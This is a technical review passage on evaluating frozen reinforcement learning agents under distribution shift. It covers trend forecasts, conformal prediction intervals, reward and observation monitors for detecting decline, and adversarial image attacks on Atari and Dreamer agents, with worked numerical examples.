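The best simple forecast in this situation is the average of all returns since the shift began, and fitting a trend makes the forecast worse. After 100 episodes, the average has a standard error of 0.1σ, while a straight line fitted to the same returns and extended by another 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.53σ. Damping the trend reduces the extra error but doesn't eliminate it.

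An agent's performance can show a real trend only if something changes from one episode to the next, such as a shift that gets worse. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, give the example of a driving system whose tyres gradually wear out. They estimate how well a policy would have done in each past episode, fit a curve to these estimates and extend the curve into the future. They do this to find policies that will do well later, but the same calculation can forecast the performance of a frozen policy.

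With a straight line and three past returns, for example, the forecast for the next episode is

ŷ₄ = −(2/3)y₁ + (1/3)y₂ + (4/3)y₃

For returns of 10, 9 and 8, the forecast is 7. The oldest return has a negative weight because a higher starting point implies a steeper decline. Chandak and colleagues' two main conditions are that the agent's actions do not influence how the environment changes and that performance changes smoothly. The method can therefore follow tyre wear but not predict a burst tyre. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) adds confidence bounds to such forecasts with a bootstrap method.

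Memory can also produce a trend in performance, even when the policy's parameters and the environment stay the same. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested frozen policies that repeatedly searched a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. Several kinds of policy could carry what they had learned into later attempts, and their success rate rose from about 15% on the first attempt to more than 80% on the ninth. A version that kept only its most recent steps did not improve in this way.

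The upward trend did not always last. Wang and colleagues also ran the policies in the same room for 4,000 steps, eight times the length of a training task. A policy called Memo, which keeps adding summaries to its memory, scored about 30 doors in a task of the training length but only 11 in the last 500 steps of the long run. Wang and colleagues' proposed policy, which overwrites a fixed-size summary, rose from 29 to 46. A forecast based on the first few attempts would not have predicted Memo's decline.

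Continuing operation can have similar effects if the environment doesn't reset between episodes. A robot's battery runs down, and a building that was too cold on Monday evening is still cold on Tuesday morning. This may create a trend in returns, or only stretches of higher and lower returns. If the correlation between returns is 0.5 for consecutive episodes and halves with each further episode, a return four points above the mean implies a forecast of two points above it for the next episode and one point for the episode after that. Ten episodes ahead, the forecast is practically the mean, so recent returns are almost useless for long forecasts.

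Finally, the agent may still be learning. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies large language model agents that improve after deployment, either by keeping past experience in their input or by updating their parameters. Across four benchmarks, keeping experience gave the largest gain of any single method, and adding reinforcement learning raised the average further. A rise in such an agent's returns can therefore reflect real improvement, but it may not continue at the same rate.

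Before trusting a trend forecast, evaluators can ask what would cause the trend. They can also test the forecasting model by fitting it to the first part of the returns they already have and predicting the rest. If the average of the earlier returns predicts the later ones just as well, evaluators have little reason to extrapolate a trend.

### Intervals for dependent data

When an agent's returns depend on earlier ones, a state-space model like that of Brodersen and colleagues can represent the dependence directly. Evaluators can add a term for runs of good or bad returns, or for seasonal patterns. The resulting forecast intervals are only as reliable as the model, and 50 or 100 noisy returns may not be enough to choose between models.

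Conformal prediction relies less on a model. It takes any forecasting method and sets the width of the interval from the errors the method has made on data not used to fit it. For a 99% interval, the basic version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Fit the forecasting method to one part of the data.
2. Use it to predict n other observations and record the absolute errors.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up.
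4. Add this error to the new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the observations would not change their joint distribution. The frozen, memoryless agent described above meets this requirement, so the interval has at least the stated coverage even if returns are far from normally distributed. A finite 99% interval requires at least 99 recorded errors, because with fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list. Ten errors, one for each seed in the 2023 protocol, support at most a 91% interval.

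Split conformal prediction often works well on time series, even though they violate its main assumption. Barber and Pananjady (2025) explain this in *Predictive inference for time series* by showing that the interval loses little coverage if the dependence between observations fades quickly compared with the length of the record. In their simulated example, the loss appeared proportional to how long the dependence lasted and inversely proportional to the number of recorded errors. This is reassuring for an agent whose performance has good and bad spells around a stable mean, but not for one whose mean is falling.

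Another option is to treat whole runs as the exchangeable units, which is easy to arrange with independent seeds in a simulator. Returns within a run may then depend on each other in any way. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) describes a version that aims to contain the entire future path of a series by dividing the allowed error rate equally among the forecast steps. For 99% coverage over 100 episodes, each episode gets an error rate of one in 10,000, which would require 9,999 runs. Recording only the largest error in each run reduces this to 99 runs, but the interval then has the same width for every episode.

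Sabashvili also compared several methods on more than 3,000 series of monthly sales, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead and a target coverage of 90%. Split conformal prediction with a separate interval width for each number of months ahead did best overall. Conventional intervals based on the normal distribution came second and also reached the target, while three conformal methods fell short of it. Conformal methods therefore don't always improve on conventional ones, and sales figures may behave differently from an agent's returns.

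Adaptive methods correct the width as new observations arrive. In adaptive conformal inference, the error rate used to set the interval changes after every forecast:

m_{t+1} = m_t + γ(m* − e_t)

Here m* is the target error rate, m_t is the current rate, γ is the step size, and e_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 0.10 to 0.055, which usually widens the next interval. Each success raises the rate by 0.005.

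The error of a forecast for 100 episodes ahead becomes known only 100 episodes later, so forecasts over long distances get this feedback late. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2024) develops a method that allows for this delay and for the correlation between errors at different distances. It guarantees at least the target coverage in the long run at each distance, without assumptions about how the data change over time. An accompanying software package, described in *conformalForecast* (2026), implements the method. Longer forecasts need more history.

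The guarantee covers an average over a long period, so misses can cluster just after a shift, when an accurate forecast matters most. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) finds that conformal methods cannot restore reliable coverage when the underlying forecast fails to follow a shifted series. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that an unexpected shift can make an interval almost certain to miss, because the forecaster must set it before seeing the new observation.

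A forecast made before a shift can still be useful afterward as a record of what the evaluator expected. Several returns in a row below the forecast interval suggest that something has changed. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a test for this kind of decline.

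## How can a decline be detected when its start is unknown?

The causal experiments compare periods before and after a known moment. An agent's operator usually doesn't know when a decline will begin, or whether it already has, so a monitor must keep testing new data as it arrives. A good monitor raises an alarm quickly after a real change but rarely when nothing has changed. A more sensitive threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

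### Why rewards break standard tests

CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a popular method from industrial quality control. It adds up how far each measurement falls below its normal level, restarts from zero whenever the total would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A lasting decline can therefore trigger an alarm even if it is too small to notice in any single measurement. Like most tests of this kind, CUSUM assumes that the measurements are independent and come from the same distribution.

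Rewards within an episode usually violate both assumptions. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of a trained agent in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-dimensional animal has to run as fast as possible. Rewards remained correlated over hundreds of steps, and their variance kept changing throughout the 1,000-step episodes.

Ignoring such correlations can cause many false alarms. The average of 100 independent rewards with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of 0.1. If every pair of rewards has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.71. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time when rewards are independent would then raise one about 41% of the time.

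A test that assumes a single normal reward level can give false alarms when rewards normally vary within an episode. For example, a robot that starts each episode from a standstill earns less in its first steps than later on, so the test could flag every new episode as a decline.

Treating each episode's return as one measurement avoids both problems if episodes are independent. But the monitor can then update only when an episode ends, and it loses all information about which steps went badly.

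### Weighting the steps of an episode

Greenberg and Mannor's test works on the individual rewards. It needs reference episodes, recorded while the frozen policy was working normally. From these, the tester estimates the mean reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each step's reward and the covariance of every pair. The test then calculates a weighted sum of the new rewards X:

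s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

Here 1 is a column of ones. The test signals a decline if s falls below a threshold. If an episode is still running, the calculation uses only the part of Σ for the steps so far, so the test can raise an alarm before the first episode ends.

Suppose an episode has two steps with independent rewards, whose standard deviations are 1 and 4. Their variances are 1 and 16, so their weights are 1 and 1/16. The table shows how a one-point drop in each reward affects the simple sum and the weighted sum, assuming normally distributed rewards and a 5% false alarm rate.

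| | Simple sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score per episode | 2 | 1.06 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 4.12 | 1.03 |
| Fall in standard deviations | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Chance of detection after ten episodes | 46% | 95% |

If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5, the weights become 1.17 and −0.08. The second weight is negative because a high second reward suggests that luck also raised the first, and the test corrects for this.

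Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test with the same false alarm rate detects a decline more often, provided that the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and the decline lowers every step's reward by the same amount. Without the normality condition, the test may not be the best one, but with enough episodes it is still at least as powerful as a test of the simple mean. To match its power, the simple mean needs G² times as many episodes, where L is the number of steps per episode:

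G² = (1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ 1)(1ᵀ Σ 1) / L²

In the example with independent rewards, this is 1.0625 × 17 / 4, or about 4.5.

The weights can be misleading if the decline is uneven. Suppose a shift lowers the second reward by eight points and raises the first by one. The return falls by seven points, but the weighted sum rises by 1 − 8/16 = 0.5, so the test is less likely than usual to raise an alarm.

A variant for partial declines assumes that only a fraction p of the steps get worse, without specifying which ones. It subtracts the mean rewards under normal operation from the observed rewards, multiplies by Σ⁻¹, adds up the values for each step across episodes and sums the lowest fraction p of these totals. For small declines and normally distributed rewards, this is close to the best possible test. Greenberg and Mannor set p to 0.9, which keeps most of the information but can leave out a few heavily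 weighted steps that improved.

### Keeping false alarms rare

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. In one of Greenberg and Mannor's experiments, the monitor tests 20 times per episode for 30 episodes, each time looking back over both a short and a long period. That makes 1,200 tests. If they were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, at least one false alarm would be practically certain.

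Dividing the 5% by 1,200 would solve this problem but make the monitor much less sensitive than necessary. Neighbouring tests share most of their data, so their false alarms tend to coincide. Greenberg and Mannor instead find the threshold with a bootstrap:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference data, putting each one back after drawing it, and join them into an artificial run.
2. Carry out every scheduled test on this run and record the smallest p-value. A p-value is the probability of a score at least this low when nothing has changed.
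3. Repeat this many times and choose the threshold that 5% of the smallest p-values fall below.

Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them. But the threshold's accuracy depends on the reference data, and normal conditions missing from those data can cause false alarms.

The 5% limit on the probability of a false alarm applies to a fixed number of episodes. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in every 30 episodes, a monitor raises one about every 600 episodes and has about an 80% chance of raising at least one in 1,000 episodes.

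Some newer monitors have a mathematical limit on false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents such a monitor for barrier certificates, which are functions meant to show that a system will stay out of unsafe states. If the certificate is valid, the probability of one or more alarms during an episode is at most a chosen value α. The limit applies to each episode separately, so false alarms still add up over a long deployment.

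### Results in three simulated environments

Greenberg and Mannor trained one agent in each of three environments and tested it under changed conditions, with 100 runs per condition.

| Environment | Task | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Lookback periods, in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Keep a pole pointing upwards | 200 | 3,000 | 3 and 30 |
| HalfCheetah | Run as fast as possible | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 and 50 |
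| Humanoid | Walk without falling | 200 | 5,000 | 3 and 30 |

The target was a 5% false alarm rate over 30 episodes, or over 50 in HalfCheetah. When nothing changed, all the tests had rates close to 5%.

The new tests did best when the researchers raised the control cost, a penalty for using force that these environments subtract from the reward. They detected the increase in 100% of runs in all three environments, usually within a few episodes. They did equally well in Pendulum when the researchers added random noise to the agent's actions. The simple mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test (a standard test for any change in several correlated averages) had very low detection rates in these cases. The simple mean missed even a tripled control cost in Pendulum, where the variance of the reward can differ between steps by a factor of up to 100,000, so a few very noisy steps hide a steady loss in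 the others.

When the control-cost penalty rises, an agent with a frozen policy earns less reward but moves as before. The control-cost results therefore show that the tests are sensitive to small changes in reward, but not that they detect worse behaviour. The changes in gravity, mass, body size and action noise are a better check of whether they do.

In HalfCheetah, rewards are noisiest late in the episode. Under some conditions, the three standard tests detected a decline more often from the first 100 steps than from ten whole episodes, because the additional data was so noisy. Of the two lookback periods, the short one quickly detected a 30% increase in control cost, but detecting a 10% increase required the long one.

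Changing the length of the pendulum's pole showed a weakness in the weighting. With a shorter pole, the heavily weighted rewards fell although the average reward rose, and the weighted test raised an alarm. With a longer pole, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and both the weighted test and the variant for partial declines did badly. Only a combination of the partial variant, the simple mean and Hotelling's test gave at least reasonable results under every condition.

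The test needs fewer reference episodes than these experiments used. Greenberg and Mannor averaged HalfCheetah's rewards over blocks of 25 steps, which leaves 40 values per episode and 820 different entries in the covariance matrix instead of about 500,000. Then 300 reference episodes were enough to set the false alarm rate reliably. With 100, some of the weights were noisy, although detection rates were similar in the two conditions tested. Results with 3,000 episodes were almost the same as with 10,000.

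### Monitoring observations

Many detectors monitor the agent's observations instead of its reward. PEDM, for example, learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as an anomaly score. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) argues that such detectors miss faults that are small at each step but persist over time, such as a smudge on a camera lens.

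The DEXTER detector cuts the observations into windows of ten steps. For each dimension of the observation, it calculates many statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. A set of random decision trees then splits the data repeatedly, and a window gets a high anomaly score if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores over all dimensions.

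An extended version, DEXTER+C, accumulates these scores with a CUSUM rule:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

A_t is the current anomaly score and Ā is its normal average. If the score normally averages 0.40 and a fault raises its average to 0.45, the sum grows by about 0.05 per step and reaches a threshold of 1 after about 20 steps.

Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents with noise that was independent from step to step. During the test, they made the noise correlated over time without changing its size. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a step after the change higher than a step before it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with noise in the observations, and in 11 of 12 with noise in the state.

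The table compares the two detectors on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Both use the CUSUM rule for the detection times. A detection time of about 200 steps means the detector usually raised no alarm before the episode ended.

| Change | PEDM, AUROC | DEXTER, AUROC | PEDM, steps to alarm | DEXTER, steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium observation noise becomes correlated | 0.60 | 0.89 | 133 | 13 |
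| Added force, minor | 0.59 | 0.72 | 127 | 48 |
| Added force, severe | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1 | 200 |

PEDM recognised the severe force almost immediately, while DEXTER missed it. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

Short detection times are hard to judge without false alarm rates. Nasvytis and colleagues aimed for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes but don't report the rate they achieved. In their published pseudocode, the sum can become negative when they set the threshold but restarts from zero during monitoring. If their program did the same, the threshold was too low and the true rate was probably above 1%. They also tested two change-point detectors, statistical methods for finding when a data stream changes. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, these usually raised an alarm within the first few steps of an episode, and their AUROC was close to 0.5.

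### Testing whether the best policy has changed

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for changes in the value of actions. The test estimates the optimal Q-function, Q(s, a), from a completed record of states, actions and rewards. Q(s, a) is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards weighted less, if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards.

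For every possible change point u in a record of length n, the test estimates one Q-function from the data before u and another from the data after it. D(u) is the average absolute difference between them over the recorded states and actions. The test statistic is

max_u D(u) × √(u(n − u)) / n

The factor after D(u) is 0.5 in the middle of the record and 0.3 one tenth of the way from either end, where one of the two estimates uses little data. A bootstrap estimates how large the statistic can get by chance. The test can detect sudden and gradual changes, and its false alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the data grows.

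Li and colleagues' test and a reward monitor can correctly give different results. If a robot starts more often from difficult positions, its returns fall, but the value of each action in each position stays the same. The reward monitor should then raise an alarm, and the test should not. Conversely, the test may detect a change that makes the task easier.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Possibly Nonstationary Environment*, Shi finds the latest change by testing the most recent stretch of data, then longer and longer stretches, until the test detects a change. The longest stretch without a change is suitable for training a new policy. Li and colleagues applied this method to a study that sent health messages to first-year doctors. In some medical specialties, accounting for the changes led to a policy estimated to add about 100 steps per person per day.

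### An information-based measure

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, monitor how closely observations, actions and outcomes are connected. Their measure, bipredictability, is

P = I(o, a; o′) / (H(o) + H(a) + H(o′))

where o is the observation, a is the action and o′ is the next observation. The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing the observation and action reduces uncertainty about the next observation. Suppose each of the three has two equally likely values, which makes one bit of entropy each. If the observation and action completely determine the next observation, I is 1 and P is 1/3. If a fault reverses the outcome a quarter of the time, I falls to 0.19 and P to 0.06.

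Hafez and colleagues tested 21 trained HalfCheetah agents under eight perturbations, for a total of 168 trials. The perturbations were three levels of action noise, two of observation noise, two external forces and a 10% increase in gravity. Each perturbation began in episode 15 of 50. The monitor raised an alarm when P or any of three related measures moved more than three standard deviations from its average over the first 14 episodes.

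| Signal | Perturbations detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four information measures | 89.3% | 42 windows |
| P alone | 73.2% | 74 windows |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 windows |

A new window started every 50 steps, so the median delays were about 2,100 steps for the four measures together and 9,200 for reward.

The 89.3% comes from four signals and the 44.0% from one, so P alone is a fairer comparison with reward. Chance may also explain many of the detections. The 36 episodes after a perturbation starts contain about 120 non-overlapping windows. Even if nothing had changed, a single normally distributed signal would have about a 28% chance of leaving the three-standard-deviation range in at least one of them, and the chance is higher for four signals. Some of the reward monitor's detections may also be false for this reason. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did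 not specifically analyze false alarms on unperturbed data. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that reports the same detection rates, adds that the rates exclude agents whose measurements were unstable before the perturbation.

Some of the perturbations that the reward monitor missed may have done little harm. Noise of 1%, for example, might barely affect an agent's running speed. Hafez and colleagues describe such cases as "silent degradation", but an early warning is useful only if performance later drops.

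### From an alarm to its cause

An alarm is evidence that a signal no longer matches its reference data. A fall in reward could come from a worn motor, harder starting positions, a faulty sensor used to calculate the reward, or chance. Attributing the fall to a particular shift requires a control run or a good prediction of what one would show. The data that triggered the alarm tend to exaggerate the loss, because alarms are more likely during an unlucky stretch. Episodes recorded after the alarm give a less biased estimate.

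Observation monitors can raise alarms about harmless changes. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen policy that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. On a set of ten kitchen tasks, the policy failed in 12% of episodes under normal conditions, 15% when the walls were blue, and 37% when the camera was moved by five centimetres and five degrees. Both changes are visible in the images, but only the camera movement did serious harm. Unusual observations can still be informative, since a score based on unusual internal activity in the policy ranked failures better than the other main methods on these tasks. Observation monitors also miss any shift that leaves the observations unchanged, as in the mirrored-camera example.

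Reward monitors don't react to harmless visual changes, but they need a reward signal during operation. A simulator calculates the reward automatically, but a warehouse robot may need a person to check whether it packed the right item. Jadhav and colleagues' monitor predicts failures from the policy's internal activity and relearns after every episode from a single label, success or failure. They point out that these labels can be late, wrong or missing, and that stopping a robot after an alarm makes it impossible to know whether it would have failed.

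Monitors can themselves fail under distribution shift. On recordings of real robot arms, Jadhav and colleagues switched to a new task and a new version of the policy without signaling the change to the monitor. A monitor that had stopped learning had an average AUROC of 0.54 for telling failures from successes, compared with 0.66 for one that kept learning. In simulation, the learning monitor raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful episodes, close to its 10% target. When the lighting and the objects changed together, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%.

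## What did the Atari experiments show?

Fujimoto and colleagues first demonstrated their protocol on agents that play Atari games. The shift was an adversarial attack, in which an attacker alters the game image to mislead the agent. This is an observation shift because it changes only the image that reaches the policy, not the game itself.

The agents came from DLR-RM's *RL Baselines3 Zoo* (2020), a public collection of trained agents, and were trained with one of two algorithms. A2C (advantage actor-critic) makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic, a second output of the network, had predicted. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns in a similar way but limits how much each update can change the policy.

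Fujimoto and colleagues tested both on nine games: Asteroids, Beam Rider, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Q*bert, Road Runner, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each agent played 100 games with each of ten seeds. In the causal runs, the attack ran from the 50th game onward. In the observational runs, it hit individual images at random. These versions of the games suit the fixed seed assumption because they have no sticky actions. The variants table in Farama Foundation's *Road Runner* confirms this lack of sticky actions for that game.

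### Counting lives instead of games

Most of these games give the player several lives, and the score accumulates until the last life ends. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points on each of its four lives in Q*bert. Its score at the end of each life is 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and then 4,000, and it is 1,000 again after the first life of the next game. A plot of these scores would rise over four lives and then drop, whether or not there was an attack.

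Fujimoto and colleagues avoid this by treating each life as an episode, which gives a flat line at 1,000. Pong has one life per game, so its runs have 100 episodes. Q*bert runs have 400, and the attack starts at episode 200.

### The fast gradient sign method

To create the attacks, Fujimoto and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image x as follows:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

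Here f is the policy network and y is an action. The loss ℓ is small when the network gives y a high probability. The gradient ∇ₓℓ contains one number for each pixel, which measures how quickly the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient becomes brighter or darker by ε.

In image classification, y is the correct label. A game has no correct labels, so attackers usually set y to the action the policy prefers on the clean image. The attack then makes that action less likely.

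Tiny changes can have a large effect because they all push in the same direction. These agents receive four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. Suppose a policy prefers "up" to "down" by a margin of 0.2, and this margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values in which every weight is 0.001 or −0.001. Moving each pixel by 0.01 in the most harmful direction lowers the margin by

28,224 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.28

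which is enough to reverse the choice. If each pixel moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the margin typically shifts by only √28,224 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0017. Real networks are not weighted sums, but over short distances they behave roughly like them.

### Results under constant and random attacks

In the causal runs, losses generally grew with ε, and performance clearly departed from the baseline when ε was 0.5 or more. PPO generally lost at least as much as A2C, and at the highest values of ε it did much worse than A2C in Q*bert and Space Invaders. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that these A2C agents are more robust to constant attacks than the PPO agents. They present the results as plots, which don't show exact losses.

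The two exceptions were Asteroids and Road Runner, where A2C's cumulative line stayed level or rose slightly under attack. This is possible because the attack makes the agent's preferred action less likely but isn't designed to directly lower its score, so the agent loses little if other actions are about as good. In Road Runner, the player can also only gain points, so no life can score below zero. An agent that was already scoring close to zero would have little to lose, although this can't explain a rise.

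PPO seemed to do better than A2C under random attacks. Its forecasts were generally higher, but the 99% prediction intervals overlapped in every game except Pong, so only the difference in Pong counted as significant under the protocol's strict overlap rule.

Stronger attacks made the forecasts less certain in Pong, widening both agents' intervals, but they narrowed PPO's intervals in Breakout. PPO's average score in Breakout was also slightly lower, and Fujimoto and colleagues attribute a drop in its highest scores to the reduced variability.

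### Why PPO could lose more and still be ahead

The two results are compatible because impact measures how far an agent's score falls, while a forecast predicts the score itself. PPO also started from higher scores. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists each agent's mean score without attacks, followed by the standard deviation. The Q*bert figures are from its *A2C Agent playing QbertNoFrameskip-v4* and *PPO Agent playing QbertNoFrameskip-v4*, and the Pong figures are from its *A2C Agent playing PongNoFrameskip-v4* and *PPO Agent playing PongNoFrameskip-v4*.

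| Game | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 3,752.5 ± 1,489.4 | 15,542.5 ± 2,987.6 |
| Pong | 17.1 ± 2.7 | 21.0 ± 0.0 |

Suppose an attack cuts PPO's and A2C's scores in Q*bert by 60% each. PPO loses about 9,300 points per game and A2C about 2,250, so the protocol ranks A2C first. But PPO still scores about 6,200 points, four times as many as A2C.

Cumulative impact would also favour A2C if an attack made both agents lose every point. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the agent's score can't fall below −21. The average score would therefore drop by 38.1 for A2C and 42 for PPO. Over 50 games, the cumulative impact would be −1,905 for A2C and −2,100 for PPO, although both agents would be playing equally badly. Reporting each game's lowest possible score alongside the scores under attack would reveal such cases.

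Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that under random attacks, PPO recovers and chooses better actions whenever it receives a clean image. These agents have no memory beyond the last four frames, so an attack on one decision does not corrupt the information they use for later ones. It can still leave the player in a bad position, such as too far from the ball to reach it.

### How large is an ε of 0.5?

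The answer depends on the pixel scale, which Fujimoto and colleagues don't state. They used the library Torchattacks, whose current version requires pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and cuts off anything outside this range. Its default ε is 8/255, or about 0.03. On this scale, an ε of 0.5 is half the range of brightness and about 16 times the default.

A change of 0.5 is large enough to turn a black pixel mid-grey. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.5 could, in principle, make the whole image a uniform grey, which would leave the agent with no information. No policy that depends on the image could withstand every attack of this size, so failing at 0.5 is weak evidence that an agent has overfitted to its training images.

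The library's limits make it unlikely that ε refers to pixel values from 0 to 255. If it did, an ε of 0.5 would be half a grey level, and the agents would be extremely fragile.

### One trained network per game

DLR-RM warns that the collection's published scores are not a quantitative benchmark because each score comes from only one run. The comparison between A2C and PPO therefore uses one trained network per algorithm and game, 18 in total.

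The nine games provide some replication, since each has its own pair of networks. But without more training seeds, the results are not good evidence that A2C generally produces more robust policies.

### Why a one-step attack understates vulnerability

An attack shows how much harm at least one perturbation of a given size can do. The worst perturbation of that size does at least as much, so every attack gives a lower bound on an agent's vulnerability. If the attack is weak, the true vulnerability can be much higher.

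The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, using the slope of the loss at the original image. If the slope changes along the way, the step can overshoot. Suppose that changing a pixel by δ raises the loss by δ − 2δ². The slope is positive at the start, so an attack with an ε of 0.5 changes the pixel by 0.5. This leaves the loss unchanged, since 0.5 − 2 × 0.5² = 0. A change of 0.25 would have raised the loss by 0.125.

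Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and recalculates the slope after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₖ), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. In the example, five steps of 0.05 lead to 0.25, and the process stops there because the slope is zero.

A one-step attack is more likely to overshoot when ε is large, so a smaller change might still defeat an agent that withstands the attack at ε = 0.3. The Atari results therefore don't establish that the agents were safe below ε = 0.5.

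Even a multi-step attack can be weak if it optimizes the wrong objective. Making the agent's preferred action less likely at every step may waste effort on harmless mistakes, while a better attacker would wait until a single wrong move would lose a life.

### Attackers that plan ahead, and guarantees

A state-adversarial decision process describes an attacker that plans ahead. As in the distorted-state model introduced earlier, the policy receives ν(s) instead of the true state s. The worst-case return of a frozen policy is

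min_ν E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where the minimum covers all distortions that keep ν(s) within a distance ε of s. Finding the best ν is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker observes the state, chooses a distortion as its action, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A learned attacker can discover that a small push now leads to a crash ten steps later. Its results are still only a lower bound on vulnerability, because its training may not find the best attack.

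Attackers of this kind can also help train more robust agents. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, describe earlier work in which an agent and an adversary are trained together, each learning to beat the other. They point out that most attacks need real-time access to the agent's observations, which a real attacker may not have.

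The paper's own attack changes only the starting layout. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, it puts an onion on an empty counter or in an empty pot. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible change would disrupt the agent's usual actions, then combines the most disruptive changes. This significantly reduced the rewards of standard agents, even though such objects are a normal part of the game.

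A certified bound puts an upper limit on vulnerability by proving that no perturbation of a given size can do more than a stated amount of harm. In the weighted-sum example, the policy preferred "up" by 0.2. With an ε of 0.007, no attack can lower this margin by more than 28,224 × 0.001 × 0.007 = 0.198, so the choice cannot change. For a real network, exact limits usually take too much computation, so certification methods prove looser ones.

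Attacks and certificates are most informative together. Suppose an agent normally gets a return of 20, the strongest known attack lowers it to 14, and a certificate guarantees at least 9. The worst-case return is then between 9 and 14. A stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow the range.

### Stronger attacks on newer agents

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with a wider range of attacks. It tests four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn a world model. Each agent compresses each image into an internal state, learns to predict how that state will change, and trains its policy on imagined sequences. The internal state also carries information from one frame to the next.

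The agents performed ten robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld collection and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as walking and balancing a pole. Without attacks, their average success rates on MetaWorld were between 97% and 100%. Each attack result is an average over 20 test runs.

Zhang and colleagues compare random noise with five attacks that have full access to the network. The attacks aim to do one of the following:

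- change the policy's choice of actions
- make the policy less certain which action to take
- lower the critic's estimate of future reward
- move the internal state away from its normal value
- make the internal state inconsistent with the world model's prediction

Every attack has a one-step version and a version with ten steps of size ε/10. The main score summarises performance over a range of values of ε. It is the area under the curve of performance against ε, divided by the area for a perfect score throughout. For example, if an agent scores 900, 600, 300 and 100 out of 1,000 when ε is 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, the result is

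0.04 × (750 + 450 + 200) / (0.12 × 1,000) = 0.47

The table shows this score for two of the agents, averaged over the one-step and ten-step versions.

| Perturbation | R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | Dreamer-InfoNCE, MetaWorld | R2-Dreamer, Control Suite | Dreamer-InfoNCE, Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Change the actions | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
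| Make the policy uncertain | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Lower the value estimate | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Move the internal state | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Contradict the prediction | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

If random noise had been the only test, both agents would have looked fairly robust. Dreamer-InfoNCE would also have ranked above R2-Dreamer on MetaWorld, although R2-Dreamer did better under four of the five attacks.

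The most damaging goal for an attack varied from task to task. Across the 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the value estimate did the most damage in 32, and making the policy uncertain did the most in 28. Changing the actions, the goal closest to the usual Atari attack's, did the most in only 12. Evaluators who use a single goal will therefore often miss the worst result their methods could have found.

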